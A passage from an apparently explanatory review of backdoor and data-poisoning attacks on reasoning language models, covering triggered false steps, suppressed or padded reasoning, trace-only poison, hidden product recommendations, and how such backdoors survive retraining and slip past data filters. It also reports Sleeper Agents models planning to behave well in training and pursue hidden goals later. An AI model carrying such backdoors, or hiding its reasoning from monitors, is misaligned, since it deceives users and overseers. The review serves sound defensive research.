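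The pattern is much less regular within single tasks. On CSQA, the middle-sized Vicuna wrote the planted step 61% of the time, while the largest, which was more accurate, wrote it only 21% of the time. GPT-3.5 was nearly as accurate as the largest Vicuna and wrote it 12% of the time. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o had almost identical ordinary accuracy, but Llama 3 8B wrote the planted step 99% of the time and GPT-4o 80%.

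A more serious problem is that the attack reduced accuracy on GSM8K questions without the trigger, from 73% to 5% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 5% for GPT-3.5. A model that fails nearly every question doesn't have a dormant backdoor, and the attack's high success rate may just mean that the model copies the extra step everywhere. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to using only poisoned examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because Xiang and colleagues also poisoned every GSM8K example for GPT-3.5 with one trigger, and its accuracy fell only from 72% to 69%.

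DarkMind provides the best evidence on newer models, although it plants its rule through an instruction rather than poisoned examples. Its trigger score is the F1 score for whether the model activates the rule when it should and not otherwise.

| Model | Letter: accuracy with no attack | Letter: trigger score | Letter: attacker's answer | Common sense: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 82% | 15% | 26% |
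| Llama 3 | 69% | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 99% | 94% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 95% | 68% |
| o1 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 72% |

On the Letter task, the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, usually recognised the trigger but rarely produced the attacker's answer, giving other wrong answers instead. The hidden instructions seem to have overloaded Llama 3, whose accuracy on questions without the trigger dropped from 69% to 32%. The attacker's answer was a changed version of the correct one, so Llama 3 could rarely produce it when it so often failed to find the correct answer.

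The table also provides little evidence about the effect of training a model to reason. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model in the sense used here, comes within about four percentage points of o1 on both tasks. The large gap is between the two weakest models and the other three, and could be due to differences in their ability to follow complicated instructions. Some recent open models remain vulnerable, with attacks succeeding more than 80% of the time when no defence is used, but this does not show that better reasoning is the cause.

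Reasoning can also work against an attack. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 calculated the attacker's answer of 126%, rejected it as nonsensical for the question, and dropped the planted step. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) found that in reasoning models backdoored through training, corrupted traces often did not affect the answer.

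A fairer test would compare the same model before and after reasoning training, using the same poisoned examples and measuring success in the reasoning trace. It would also measure how well each version learns a harmless rule from examples. If reasoning training raised both success rates by about the same amount, the likely cause would be better learning from the prompt. The original claim would have much stronger support if only the harmful rule became easier to plant.

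## Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

BadChain and DarkMind stop working once someone removes the corrupted text from the prompt. Fine-tuning stores a backdoor in the model's weights, so there is no such text to remove, and every copy of the model carries the backdoor.

### How training links a trigger to a way of reasoning

The method is the same as with the poisoned film reviews, except that the altered records also change the reasoning. The attacker adds the trigger τ to some of the questions and replaces the trace Z with one, Z′, that shows the planted behaviour. The answer y may also change, to y′. Training on the mixture pushes down

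−Σ log P(Z, y | x) − Σ log P(Z′, y′ | x + τ)

where the first sum covers the clean records and the second the poisoned ones. A model that ignored the trigger would do badly on one sum or the other, because similar questions would call for two different kinds of trace. The easiest way to do well on both is to write Z′ when the trigger is present and Z when it is absent. Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, call this an implicit contrastive signal.

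The trigger probably doesn't have to control the whole trace. A model writes one token at a time, so the trigger may only need to make the first few tokens of the planted pattern likely. The model then continues from those tokens.

Behaviour on clean questions changes little because the model could already write good traces for them, so the clean records produce small errors and small adjustments. If the planted behaviour starts to appear on clean questions, the errors on those records grow and training corrects it. The attack can also work by changing only a small fraction of the model's weights. In *ShadowCoT*, Zhao and colleagues altered about 0.15% of one model's weights and their attack succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 93.1% when they altered all of them.

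If this explanation is right, a backdoor trained without enough contrast should trigger on the wrong inputs. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports this result for GPT-3.5, which was trained to make a dangerous driving decision in one particular street scene. At first the model also made that decision in 96% of similar but harmless scenes. Rewriting the poisoned reasoning and adding harmless look-alikes to the training data cut these false triggers to 10%, but the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 18%. Also giving the dangerous and harmless cases visibly different styles of reasoning brought the success rate back up to 78%, with false triggers at 12%. Apparently, the model learned to switch between two styles of reasoning more easily than between two decisions reached in the same style.

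### Corrupted reasoning

BALD, a set of attacks by Jiao and colleagues, targets embodied agents, which are systems such as cars and household robots that act in the physical world. The attacker fine-tunes a model for driving or housework, publishes it, and relies on its good performance to attract users. When the backdoor is triggered, the model's reasoning trace contains a plausible but false reason for the harmful decision, such as an invented traffic rule.

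The simplest trigger is a word. In both driving tests, it produced the harmful decision 100% of the time on GPT-3.5, Llama2 and PaLM2, with little or no loss of accuracy on inputs without the trigger. However, the attacker has to get the word into the text that the running system sends to the model. A trigger scene is less reliable but doesn't require that access, since the attacker can put an object by the road.

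| Model and driving test | Harmful decision in the trigger scene | Harmful decision in similar scenes | Clean accuracy after honest fine-tuning | Clean accuracy with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HighwayEnv | 95% | 13% | 100% | 78% |
| Llama2, HighwayEnv | 74% | 23% | 100% | 94% |
| PaLM2, HighwayEnv | 100% | 42% | 99% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5, nuScenes | 78% | 12% | 72% | 64% |
| Llama2, nuScenes | 86% | 16% | 70% | 66% |
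| PaLM2, nuScenes | 36% | 2% | 74% | 70% |

The average success rate is 78%, and clean accuracy is on average about 10 points lower than after fine-tuning without a backdoor. PaLM2 most clearly shows the trade-off between reacting to the trigger scene and ignoring similar ones. On one test it reacted to the trigger scene every time but also to 42% of similar scenes, while on the other it mostly ignored both.

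A loss of 20 points should reveal the backdoor only to someone who can compare the model with one fine-tuned without the backdoor. Most users would compare the downloaded model with the general model it came from. GPT-3.5 scored 69% on HighwayEnv before any fine-tuning, so the backdoored version, at 78%, would look like an improvement.

A third version of BALD targets systems that look up notes about past situations before deciding. The attacker adds a note that is factually correct but contains the trigger word. With a rare and very specific scene, the system found the note and made the harmful decision at least 95% of the time. With a more ordinary scene, it found the note only 35.5% of the time, but the attack worked every time it found the note.

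BadChain succeeded between 6% and 48% of the time on the same driving tests. The models had already been fine-tuned for the task, which seems to make them less likely to copy a pattern from a few examples.

ShadowCoT requires more access than BALD. It alters the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. Zhao and colleagues find the heads most involved in a type of task, then train alternative versions of them on fluent traces that contain a subtle mistake. When the model is in use, a separate program compares each question with the trigger and switches on the alternative heads if the two are similar enough. Other added components nudge the model's internal state and its choice of words as the trace grows.

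The attacker therefore has to control both the weights and some of the software that runs the model. A user who ran the downloaded weights with standard software would probably avoid at least part of the attack, because the attack's success rate fell from 91.3% to 78.4% without the components that steer the model during generation.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models with at most 7 billion weights. Their headline success rate of 94.4% is their best single result, for Mistral-7B on algebra. Averaged over four tasks, Mistral-7B gave a wrong answer to 88.4% of triggered questions, and 82.8% of its traces counted as hijacked. Its clean accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 88.8%. The paper reports Mistral-7B's success rate on GSM8K as both 77.4% and 91.1%.

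Both measures also overcount. One treats any wrong answer as a success, as with some of DarkMind's triggers, and the other treats any step that differs from the reference solution as hijacked, even if it is a valid alternative. Counting every wrong answer distorts the results most when the success rate is low. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a backdoor trained on one task transfers to others because it still "succeeded" there 21% to 33% of the time. The clean model already got 8% to 14% of those questions wrong, so the backdoor added roughly 10 to 25 percentage points.

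In some triggered cases, the answer was wrong even though no step in the trace had changed. This happened more often with the weaker models and on easier tasks.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unreal Thinking*, deliberately create that kind of mismatch and then remove it. Their attacker publishes an adapter advertised as an upgrade for a popular open model. In the first stage of training, the model learns to respond to the trigger with a harmful answer after a trace that is harmless or leans towards refusing. In the second stage, the attacker replaces those traces with ones that lead up to the harmful answer. The training has two stages because Chang and colleagues found that teaching the answer and the reasoning at the same time was unstable.

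The experiments covered DeepSeek-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B, using two collections of harmful requests. After the first stage, the trigger produced harmful answers 90% to 100% of the time, but none of the reasoning traces followed the attacker's pattern. After the second stage, harmful answers stayed at 90% to 100%, and 98% to 100% of the traces followed the pattern.

The backdoored models lost little ordinary ability. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89% to 87% for Qwen and from 79% to 76% for Llama. DeepSeek's rose from 39% to 51%, probably because the training data included good mathematical traces. The paper also reports a rise to 81% for DeepSeek, but in that comparison the backdoored model had five attempts at each question and the original model had one.

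The backdoored DeepSeek model would even have scored better than the original on a safety test that didn't include the trigger. The original complied with 22% of the harmful requests in one collection and 33% in the other. The backdoored version complied with only 0% and 2%, because its clean training examples had taught it to refuse.

The attack also exposes a gap in Guo and colleagues' definition of a reasoning backdoor. Each step in a trace that plans a harmful answer can follow logically from the request and the steps before it, so a verifier that looks only for unsupported steps could pass the trace.

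### Suppressed reasoning

An attacker can also make the model skip its reasoning. *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who can fine-tune a reasoning model and pass it on. The clean training records keep their reasoning traces, while the poisoned ones go straight from the question to the answer. *BoT* uses both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. In the latter, the model learns to prefer replies without a trace when the trigger is present, and replies with one otherwise.

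The tests covered Marco-o1, QwQ-32B and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. With an ordinary-looking phrase as the trigger, 92.9% to 100% of triggered replies had no reasoning trace. Asking the models to answer without thinking suppressed the trace 56% of the time on Marco-o1 and never on the other four, so the fine-tuning was clearly more effective than the request alone.

Zhu and colleagues report "clean accuracy" above 96%, but this measures only how often the model still wrote a trace when the trigger was absent. The table gives the share of correct answers for the models they backdoored through supervised fine-tuning.

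| Model | Test | Original model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | MATH-500 | 92.8% | 93.0% | 25.0% |
| Marco-o1 | MATH-500 | 93.2% | 89.0% | 23.8% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 90.6% | 87.0% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME 2024 | 55.5% | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| Marco-o1 | AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% |

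The backdoor usually lowers accuracy on clean questions by a few points at most. The exception is QwQ on AIME, where accuracy fell by a third without the trigger, though this is a drop of only five questions on a 30-question test. With the trigger, accuracy falls more on questions that need more reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-7B lost about 3% of its accuracy on the easiest mathematics problems and 83% on the hardest. A tester who tried the trigger only on simple sums might therefore miss its effect on the answers.

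A model that leaves its reasoning trace empty may still be reasoning. The success measure checks only whether there is any text between the markers that enclose the trace. After preference training, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model left that space empty 99.8% of the time but still wrote an average of 641 tokens per triggered reply, so some of its reasoning may have moved into the answer.

Hu and colleagues point out that skipping the trace defeats defences that check it, but a missing trace is easy to detect. An operator who can see the traces could reject any reply without one, or run the question again. A missing trace would be harder to recognise as a sign of an attack if the model normally answers easy questions directly.

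### Lengthened reasoning

Over-long reasoning costs money and time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadThink*, estimate that a trigger could turn a reply of about 300 tokens, taking 5 to 10 seconds, into one of about 10,000 tokens, taking 3 to 5 minutes and 26 times as much energy. Their attacker can alter only part of the fine-tuning data, which is less access than the other attacks in this section require. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

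(1 if the answer is unchanged, otherwise 0) × (length of triggered trace / length of clean trace)

so a longer trace counts for nothing if it changes the answer. In the poisoned records, a long and fluent but empty passage comes before the original trace, which stays intact.

Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the triggered trace is more than twice as long as the clean one. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in all but one of their main tests, which covered six models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Triggered traces were 7 to 17.6 times as long as clean ones on MATH-500, and 30 to 64 times as long on the easier GSM8K problems.

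The ratio can be higher on easy questions even if the backdoor is no more powerful there. If the padding adds about P tokens to a trace that would normally have L, the ratio is 1 + P/L, which is larger when the normal trace is short. The number of extra tokens is a better measure of the extra computation than the ratio.

The evidence that answers stay the same is weak. Liu and colleagues used only 15 questions for each model and dataset, after removing outliers and degenerate traces. The trigger changed the smallest model's accuracy by 37 points on MATH-500, in the same test that produced the 17.6-fold increase, and by 82 points on GSM8K. It's unclear whether accuracy rose or fell. Under the paper's formula, a negative value means that accuracy improved, but an 82-point improvement would require the clean model to have answered fewer than one question in five correctly, so a collapse seems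 more likely. The 14-billion-weight model is better evidence for the attack, since its MATH-500 traces grew 17.1-fold with no recorded change in accuracy. On clean questions, most models' accuracy changed by less than 8 points, or about one question.

*BadReasoner*, by Yi and colleagues, describes a backdoor whose effect the attacker can adjust. The attacker publishes a finished model and later sends questions containing the trigger to any service that uses it. A stronger trigger produces more rounds of unnecessary checking, so the attacker can choose between a slight slowdown and a serious one. The models wrote still longer traces when the trigger was stronger than any in their training data, which suggests that they had learned a relationship between trigger strength and trace length rather than memorised individual cases.

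The paper reports average trace lengths instead of a success rate. On QwQ-32B, Marco-o1 and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1, traces became roughly two to six times as long as those of a model fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy on questions without the trigger mostly stayed within 5 percentage points of the clean model's, on samples of 100 questions. Accuracy often rose with the trigger. For example, DeepSeek-R1-7B went from 28% to 64% on MATH-500 at the stronger setting. Yi and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra reasoning.

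Yi and colleagues' clean model is a poor baseline, however. It scored only 38% on MATH-500 without the trigger, while Zhu and colleagues measured 92.8% for the original DeepSeek-R1-7B. Most traces in Yi and colleagues' fine-tuning data were under 500 tokens, and their clean model wrote about 270 tokens per MATH-500 problem. The original model wrote nearly 2,000 in Zhu and colleagues' tests, although on different questions. Even the longest triggered traces were only about 900 tokens. The attack seems to have restored some of the reasoning that the fine-tuning had removed, so it's hard to say how much it would lengthen the traces of a model that already reasons at full length.

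### Does later training remove the backdoor?

A company that downloads a model will often train it further, but this may not remove a planted backdoor. In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave a later one. Others produced a hostile sentence when a marker appeared. The backdoors survived the standard safety training of the time, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and were most persistent in the largest models.

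Adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it, could make matters worse. The model stopped producing the hostile sentence in response to the testers' prompts but still produced it after the real trigger, because the training had taught it to recognise that trigger more precisely.

Some of the models had a scratchpad for reasoning before the answer, and the researchers trained them on traces containing a plan to behave well during training and pursue a hidden goal afterwards. The backdoors in these models were especially persistent, as were those in models trained on the same examples with the reasoning removed. The second result is more worrying for anyone who checks traces, because a monitor could read the plan in the first group's scratchpads, but the second group wrote no reasoning.

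Attacks on reasoning models have also survived light retraining. BoT remained after fine-tuning on 50 clean examples, and BadReasoner after 100. These tests are small, but there is reason to expect clean data to work poorly, because a backdoored model already does well on clean questions. Training on more of them produces small errors and therefore small weight updates. None of the examples contains the trigger, so the training doesn't directly correct the model's response to it.

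Chang and colleagues had more success with traces in which the model explicitly checks whether a request is safe. After training on these, their backdoored models gave harmful answers to at most 1% of triggered requests, even though the training data did not identify the trigger. But the models also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so the repair seems to work by making them more cautious in general. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate on such requests rose from 15% to 34%, and Qwen's from 16% to 30%.

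*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also removes backdoors without knowing the trigger. It searches for a disturbance inside the model that sets off the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite it. This cut the success rate of one group of attacks from over 95% to under 1%, and that of a second group, which made models write malicious code, from 47% to zero. The defender has to specify the unwanted behaviour in advance, which is fairly easy for harmful answers or missing traces but much harder for a false step, because it could take almost any form.

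### How many poisoned examples are enough?

The fine-tuning studies used very little poisoned data. The table shows small amounts that worked, although not every paper looked for the minimum.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Share of the fine-tuning data | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALD, word trigger | – | 7.5% | Harmful decision nearly 100% of the time |
| BadThink | about 50 | 10% | All traces at least doubled in length |
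| BadReasoner | 40 | 29% | Stronger trigger gives longer traces |
| BoT | 200 | 50% | No trace 93% to 100% of the time |

The poisoned examples are few, but they make up a large share of the training data because most of the datasets contain only a few hundred records. Someone who slipped 50 poisoned traces into a public collection of 100,000 would control 0.05% of it. These experiments can't show whether that would be enough to plant a backdoor, because they don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share.

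A 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

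Chang and colleagues' results suggest the same for reasoning. When they kept 80 poisoned traces and increased the clean data from 4,000 examples to 6,000, the attack did not weaken. With 5,000 clean examples, the backdoored DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to 12% and 18% of requests without the trigger in the two collections. With 6,000, it gave none, and the trigger still worked at least 99% of the time. Adding clean data to a suspect dataset could therefore make a backdoor harder to notice without making it less effective.

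The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues may not be enough to plant every kind of reasoning backdoor. In their main experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, a simple response that is the same whatever the question. Skipping or padding the trace is almost as simple, and BadReasoner's 40 examples suggest that such behaviours are easy to teach. A false step that fits the problem, leads to a believable answer and appears only under the right condition is harder to learn, and may take many more examples.

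## Poisoned reasoning with clean questions and answers

Most of the fine-tuning attacks described so far leave something for a careful developer to find in the training data, such as an odd phrase in the question, a wrong answer or a missing trace. An attacker can avoid all of these by altering only the trace:

(x, Z, y) → (x, Z′, y)

The attack leaves the question x and the answer y unchanged, so a developer could recompute every answer, find them all correct, and still train on poisoned reasoning.

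Correct answers are weak evidence of sound traces even when nobody has tampered with the data. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines models trained on artificial grade-school mathematics problems, for which a program can check the traces. At a reasoning depth of 15, 0.5% of correct answers had an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at a depth of 20 and 31.6% at 23. Correct answers are therefore the weakest evidence of valid traces on the deepest problems, where traces are also hardest to check by eye.

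### Poison split across many records

In September 2025, Hanna Foerster and colleagues introduced an attack called decomposed reasoning poison in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*. They fine-tuned Qwen 32B, an open model, on the 1,000 traces of s1K plus a varying number of poisoned records. The main test used four similar problems: finding the last three digits of a factorial, or of a product of Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers. In a poisoned record, the trace starts on the problem in the question, then switches to solving another of the four, with a statement that the two are equivalent. The final answer is still correct for the original question.

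Each record contains only one link, either from factorials to Fibonacci numbers, from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, or from Lucas to Mersenne numbers. A model that learned all three links could in principle go from factorials to Mersenne numbers. The trigger is the problem itself, however the user words it.

Foerster and colleagues illustrate the danger of splitting with three pieces of security advice: choose a strong password that you can remember, store important notes somewhere easy to find, and email yourself a backup of critical information. Each sounds reasonable, but someone who follows all three could end up with one much-reused password stored in their email. The experiment did not test fragments as innocuous as these. Each of its links contains a false claim, such as that a factorial is a product of Fibonacci numbers, which a reader could catch without seeing the other links.

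The table gives the results on 400 questions, 100 for each problem, with numbers that were not in the training data. A trace counts as diverted only if it ends on the wrong problem.

| Poisoned records | Share of training data | Diverted traces | Diverted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| 60 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67% |
| 90 | 8.3% | 23.75% | 5.5% | 67.25% |
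| 150 | 13.0% | 58% | 11.75% | 67.5% |
| 210 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14% | 68% |

At the highest poison rate, the attack diverted 63.75% of traces but few answers. That figure understates how well the links worked, because the Mersenne problem comes last and has no onward link. Excluding its 100 questions, the rate is 85%.

However, at most 6% of traces contained two links in a row, and at most 3% contained all three. The model mostly learned three separate backdoors, so the new part of the attack, splitting the poison, had little effect.

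Ordinary tests would not have exposed the poisoning. The model scored 89.0% on MATH-500 after clean fine-tuning and between 87.2% and 90.8% after poisoned fine-tuning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, every poisoned version scored slightly higher than the clean one. All nine poisoned versions did worse on AIME 2024, but by only two to six questions out of 30, and there was only one clean version to compare them with.

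### Why the answers mostly stayed correct

Foerster and colleagues offer two explanations: the model corrects itself while reasoning, and there is a break between its thinking and its answering.

The evidence for self-correction is weak. The model explicitly disputed a false link in only 17 of 680 traces (2.5%). In one of these, it went back and forth over whether the question was about factorials or Fibonacci numbers, considered a translation error, and then solved the Fibonacci problem anyway. Other traces dropped the false link without comment, but the paper gives no count of them.

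Self-correction also can't explain much of the gap between traces and answers, because a trace that returns to the original problem isn't counted as diverted. This kind of self-correction lowers the 63.75%, but doesn't explain why so many traces that ended on the wrong problem were followed by an answer to the right one.

There is better evidence for a break between thinking and answering. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest number of time intervals to remove so that none of the rest overlap. In the trace, the model worked out how many conference rooms the intervals would need. In the answer, it went back to counting removals, although it gave 3 instead of the correct 2. Special markers in the model's output show where the trace and the answer begin. Some replies contained extra markers by mistake, and the model's reasoning could switch to a different problem at each one. Foerster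 and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate the trace marker with poisoned reasoning and the answer marker with normal reasoning.

The researchers tested this idea by training the model with an artificial marker both in the poisoned traces and at the start of the answer. At the highest poison rate, diverted answers rose from 14% to 19.25%. The paper gives the largest relative increase as 165%, but this seems to refer to a rise from 5% to 8.25%, which is 65%. Markers apparently have some influence, but most answers still returned to the original problem.

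A simpler explanation is that the model learned from its training data to ignore the trace. Every poisoned record paired a trace about one problem with the correct answer to another, so relying on the trace would have led to the wrong answer. Foerster and colleagues raise this possibility, and one of their tests supports it. When they also poisoned the answers for the last link, 84% of answers to that problem were diverted. The rate stayed at about 14% for the first two links, whose training answers were still clean.

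Research without any attacker supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes, using traces from a standard search algorithm. They then trained other models on traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace was unrelated to its maze. These models found routes about as well as those trained on the proper traces, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze. The models had only half a billion weights and learned a single task, so the result may not carry over to large language models. But *Position* (2025) reports a similar result for pretrained Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned to answer questions. Training on incorrect traces with correct answers worked better than training on correct traces.

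If the training data caused the break, developers should not treat it as a natural defence against poisoned reasoning. The break also does not protect people who use the trace itself.

### Thought-Transfer

Thought-Transfer, which Chaudhari and colleagues published in January 2026, also leaves questions and answers clean, but it affects the model's answers far more often. In the main experiments, the researchers altered the traces for 10 organic chemistry problems among the 1,000 problems in s1K, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the altered dataset. Each altered trace still solved its problem but included a digression with the attacker's message. In one version, the digression recommended a particular VPN, a service that encrypts internet traffic. When users asked the fine-tuned model about online privacy, it usually recommended that VPN.

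A separate experiment on programming altered 200 of 20,000 traces. The success rates below are for answers, each measured on 100 questions.

| Subject of altered traces | What users ask about | Planted behaviour | Attack success in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry textbooks | Recommends a fictional book | 79% |
| Chemistry | Aromaticity, a property of certain molecules | Wrongly limits it to benzene-like structures | 43% |
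| Chemistry | Online privacy | Recommends a particular VPN | 69% |
| Chemistry | Online privacy | Overstates how anonymous a VPN makes users | 22% |
| Programming | Programs that collect data from websites | Uses an unverified software library | 98% |

The paper's headline figure of over 70% applies to only two of the five tests, and the average is 62%. The unverified library attack is probably the most dangerous, since an attacker could publish malicious code under that name and wait for programs written by the model to download it. The textbook and aromaticity attacks had no effect on 100 questions about other subjects.

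The dataset contains no questions about online privacy, but the attacker altered the chemistry traces to discuss protecting data and recommend the VPN by name. The model therefore doesn't have to work out a view about privacy from chemistry. It probably just learns the added passage and repeats the recommendation when a user raises the topic, so the attack is less strange than the word "transfer" suggests.

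The claimed benchmark gains of 10% to 15% are relative to the original model before any reasoning training. After training on the data with the VPN recommendation, the model's score rose from 78.0% to 88.2% on MATH-500, from 39.4% to 51.0% on GPQA, and from 20.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2024. Scores stayed much the same when Chaudhari and colleagues varied the poison rate, so the gains must come mainly from the clean reasoning data. The poison does little to hide or reduce these gains, which is enough for an attacker, because a developer who downloads the dataset will see the model improve and have a reason to keep using the data.

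The effect also survived further training. After fine-tuning on clean reasoning data, the success rate of one attack went from 81% to 80%. Preference training on mathematics, which the researchers tried only on a 3-billion-parameter model, reduced it from 60% to 51%. But the model's MATH-500 score also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%, so the training seems to have damaged its abilities in general. Letting the 14-billion-parameter model reason for longer left the success rate for the recommendations at around 80%. The success rate for the false concept fell by 12 points as the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the false concept returned at limits of 4,096 tokens or more.

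### Why Thought-Transfer changes answers more often

Chaudhari and colleagues connect the low success of decomposed poison to its clean answers, but this can't be the full explanation, because Thought-Transfer keeps its answers clean too. The amount of poison can't explain the difference either, since Thought-Transfer succeeded with 1% while decomposed poison used up to 17.4%. Splitting the poison also doesn't explain it, because even single links usually failed to change the answer.

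Whether the attack succeeds probably depends on the type of behaviour it targets. A model can recommend a VPN and still answer the user's question correctly, but a diverted mathematics answer has to replace one that the model could work out itself. Thought-Transfer's results fit this explanation. Recommendations succeeded 79% and 69% of the time, while false concepts succeeded only 43% and 22% in the same subjects. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the false concepts have to compete with correct information from pre-training.

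Another likely reason is that the two attacks train on different questions. Decomposed poison includes the trigger problem and its correct answer in the training data, so the model learns to answer that problem correctly. Thought-Transfer includes no questions about the target topic, so nothing in the data teaches the model to leave the recommendation out of its answer. The 84% result for poisoned answers is consistent with this explanation, but neither paper tested it directly. Researchers could test it by adding privacy questions with unbiased answers to Thought-Transfer's training data. If the VPN recommendations became much rarer, developers would have a fairly easy way to protect the topics they care about most.

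The success rates aren't directly comparable, either. Thought-Transfer counts any answer that contains the planted behaviour as a success, while decomposed poison counts only answers that address a different problem, which is a much stricter test.

### Filtering the traces

The obvious defence is to remove poisoned traces before training. Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to check each question, trace and answer for logical inconsistencies. They tested this method on 210 clean records and 210 from each of three poisoned sets: the number problems, one about overlapping intervals, and one about increasing sequences.

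Chaudhari and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each record's consistency from 1 to 10. They told it to accept reasonable false starts and flag only irrelevant material. They tested two versions of Thought-Transfer, one that added the attacker's message to the end of the original trace and one that used a language model to blend it in.

| Filter | Poisoned data | Poisoned records caught | False positive rate |
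|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Number problems | 98.6% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Interval problems | 63.8% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Sequence problems | 66.8% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thought-Transfer, message added at the end | 41% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thought-Transfer, message blended in | 18% | 14% |

DeepSeek-R1 flagged so many clean records because good reasoning data often contains mistakes and detours. If a developer used it to filter 1,000 clean records and 210 poisoned interval records, it would remove about 439 clean records and 134 poisoned ones. The poisoned share would fall only from 17.4% to 11.9%.

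The filter would do much better on the number problems, leaving only about 3 of the 210 poisoned records. In the attack experiments, even 30 records were too few to divert any traces, so the filter would probably stop this version of the attack. The developer would still lose 44% of the clean data, which might be acceptable for a large collection but a serious loss for a small, carefully chosen one.

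Foerster and colleagues also tried to sort the flagged records by type of inconsistency. The groups included calculation errors, contradictions and mistakes about increasing sequences. Some of these groups came from the poison, but a developer who didn't already know what the attacker had done would have trouble telling which.

They also consider the method too slow for industrial datasets, at about 45 seconds per record. Checking the 228,000 rows of OpenThoughts-114k one at a time would take almost four months. But the time is a smaller problem than the false positives, because the checks are independent and running 100 at once would take little more than a day.

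Filtering by Gemini's ratings produced fewer false positives but missed most of the poisoned records. At a stricter setting with a 2% false positive rate, it caught 4% of them. Even at a 14% false positive rate, a developer filtering the 1,000 records in s1K would remove about 139 clean records and only two of the ten poisoned ones, assuming the attacker had blended in the message. The test may also be slightly unfair. All the poisoned traces were about chemistry while the clean ones covered other subjects, so some of the difference in scores could reflect how Gemini rates chemistry.

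Chaudhari and colleagues also tested perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model. For a trace of n tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where exp is the exponential function. Text that the model predicts well has a low perplexity. The idea is that tampering should make a trace less natural and therefore raise its score, but the scores of clean and poisoned traces overlapped heavily. A cut-off that removed 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than deleting traces at random.

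Two other filters seem worth testing. One would search for names that recur across many traces but don't appear in the questions or answers, such as a VPN that keeps appearing in chemistry traces. It should work better on recommendations than on false concepts. The other would discard all the traces and have a trusted model write new ones. The questions and answers are clean in both attacks, so this should remove the poison, but it could be expensive and would require a trusted model that can solve the problems.

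Filtering may have more basic limits. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, poisoned ordinary questions and answers instead of reasoning traces. They had a model write short answers while secretly favouring a particular person, country or religion, then removed every answer that visibly showed the preference. Models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. The attack still worked against 11 defences applied to the data, including rewriting every answer and using a filter built with exact knowledge of the attack. A classifier trained on examples of the poison identified the right one of five categories only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

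Adding clean data may weaken this attack. In one experiment, 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the poisoned share mattered more than the number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simpler backdoors. Draganov and colleagues recommend testing models after training, although their tests only sometimes detected the attack and worked less well when the preference needed a trigger.

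A backdoor can come from data that contains no example of the bad behaviour. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a study that trained a model on a film character's good goals. When the researchers told the model that the year was that of an earlier film, in which the character was a villain, it adopted the villain's goals. A filter for harmful goals would have found none in the training data.

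### Has anyone found one in public use?

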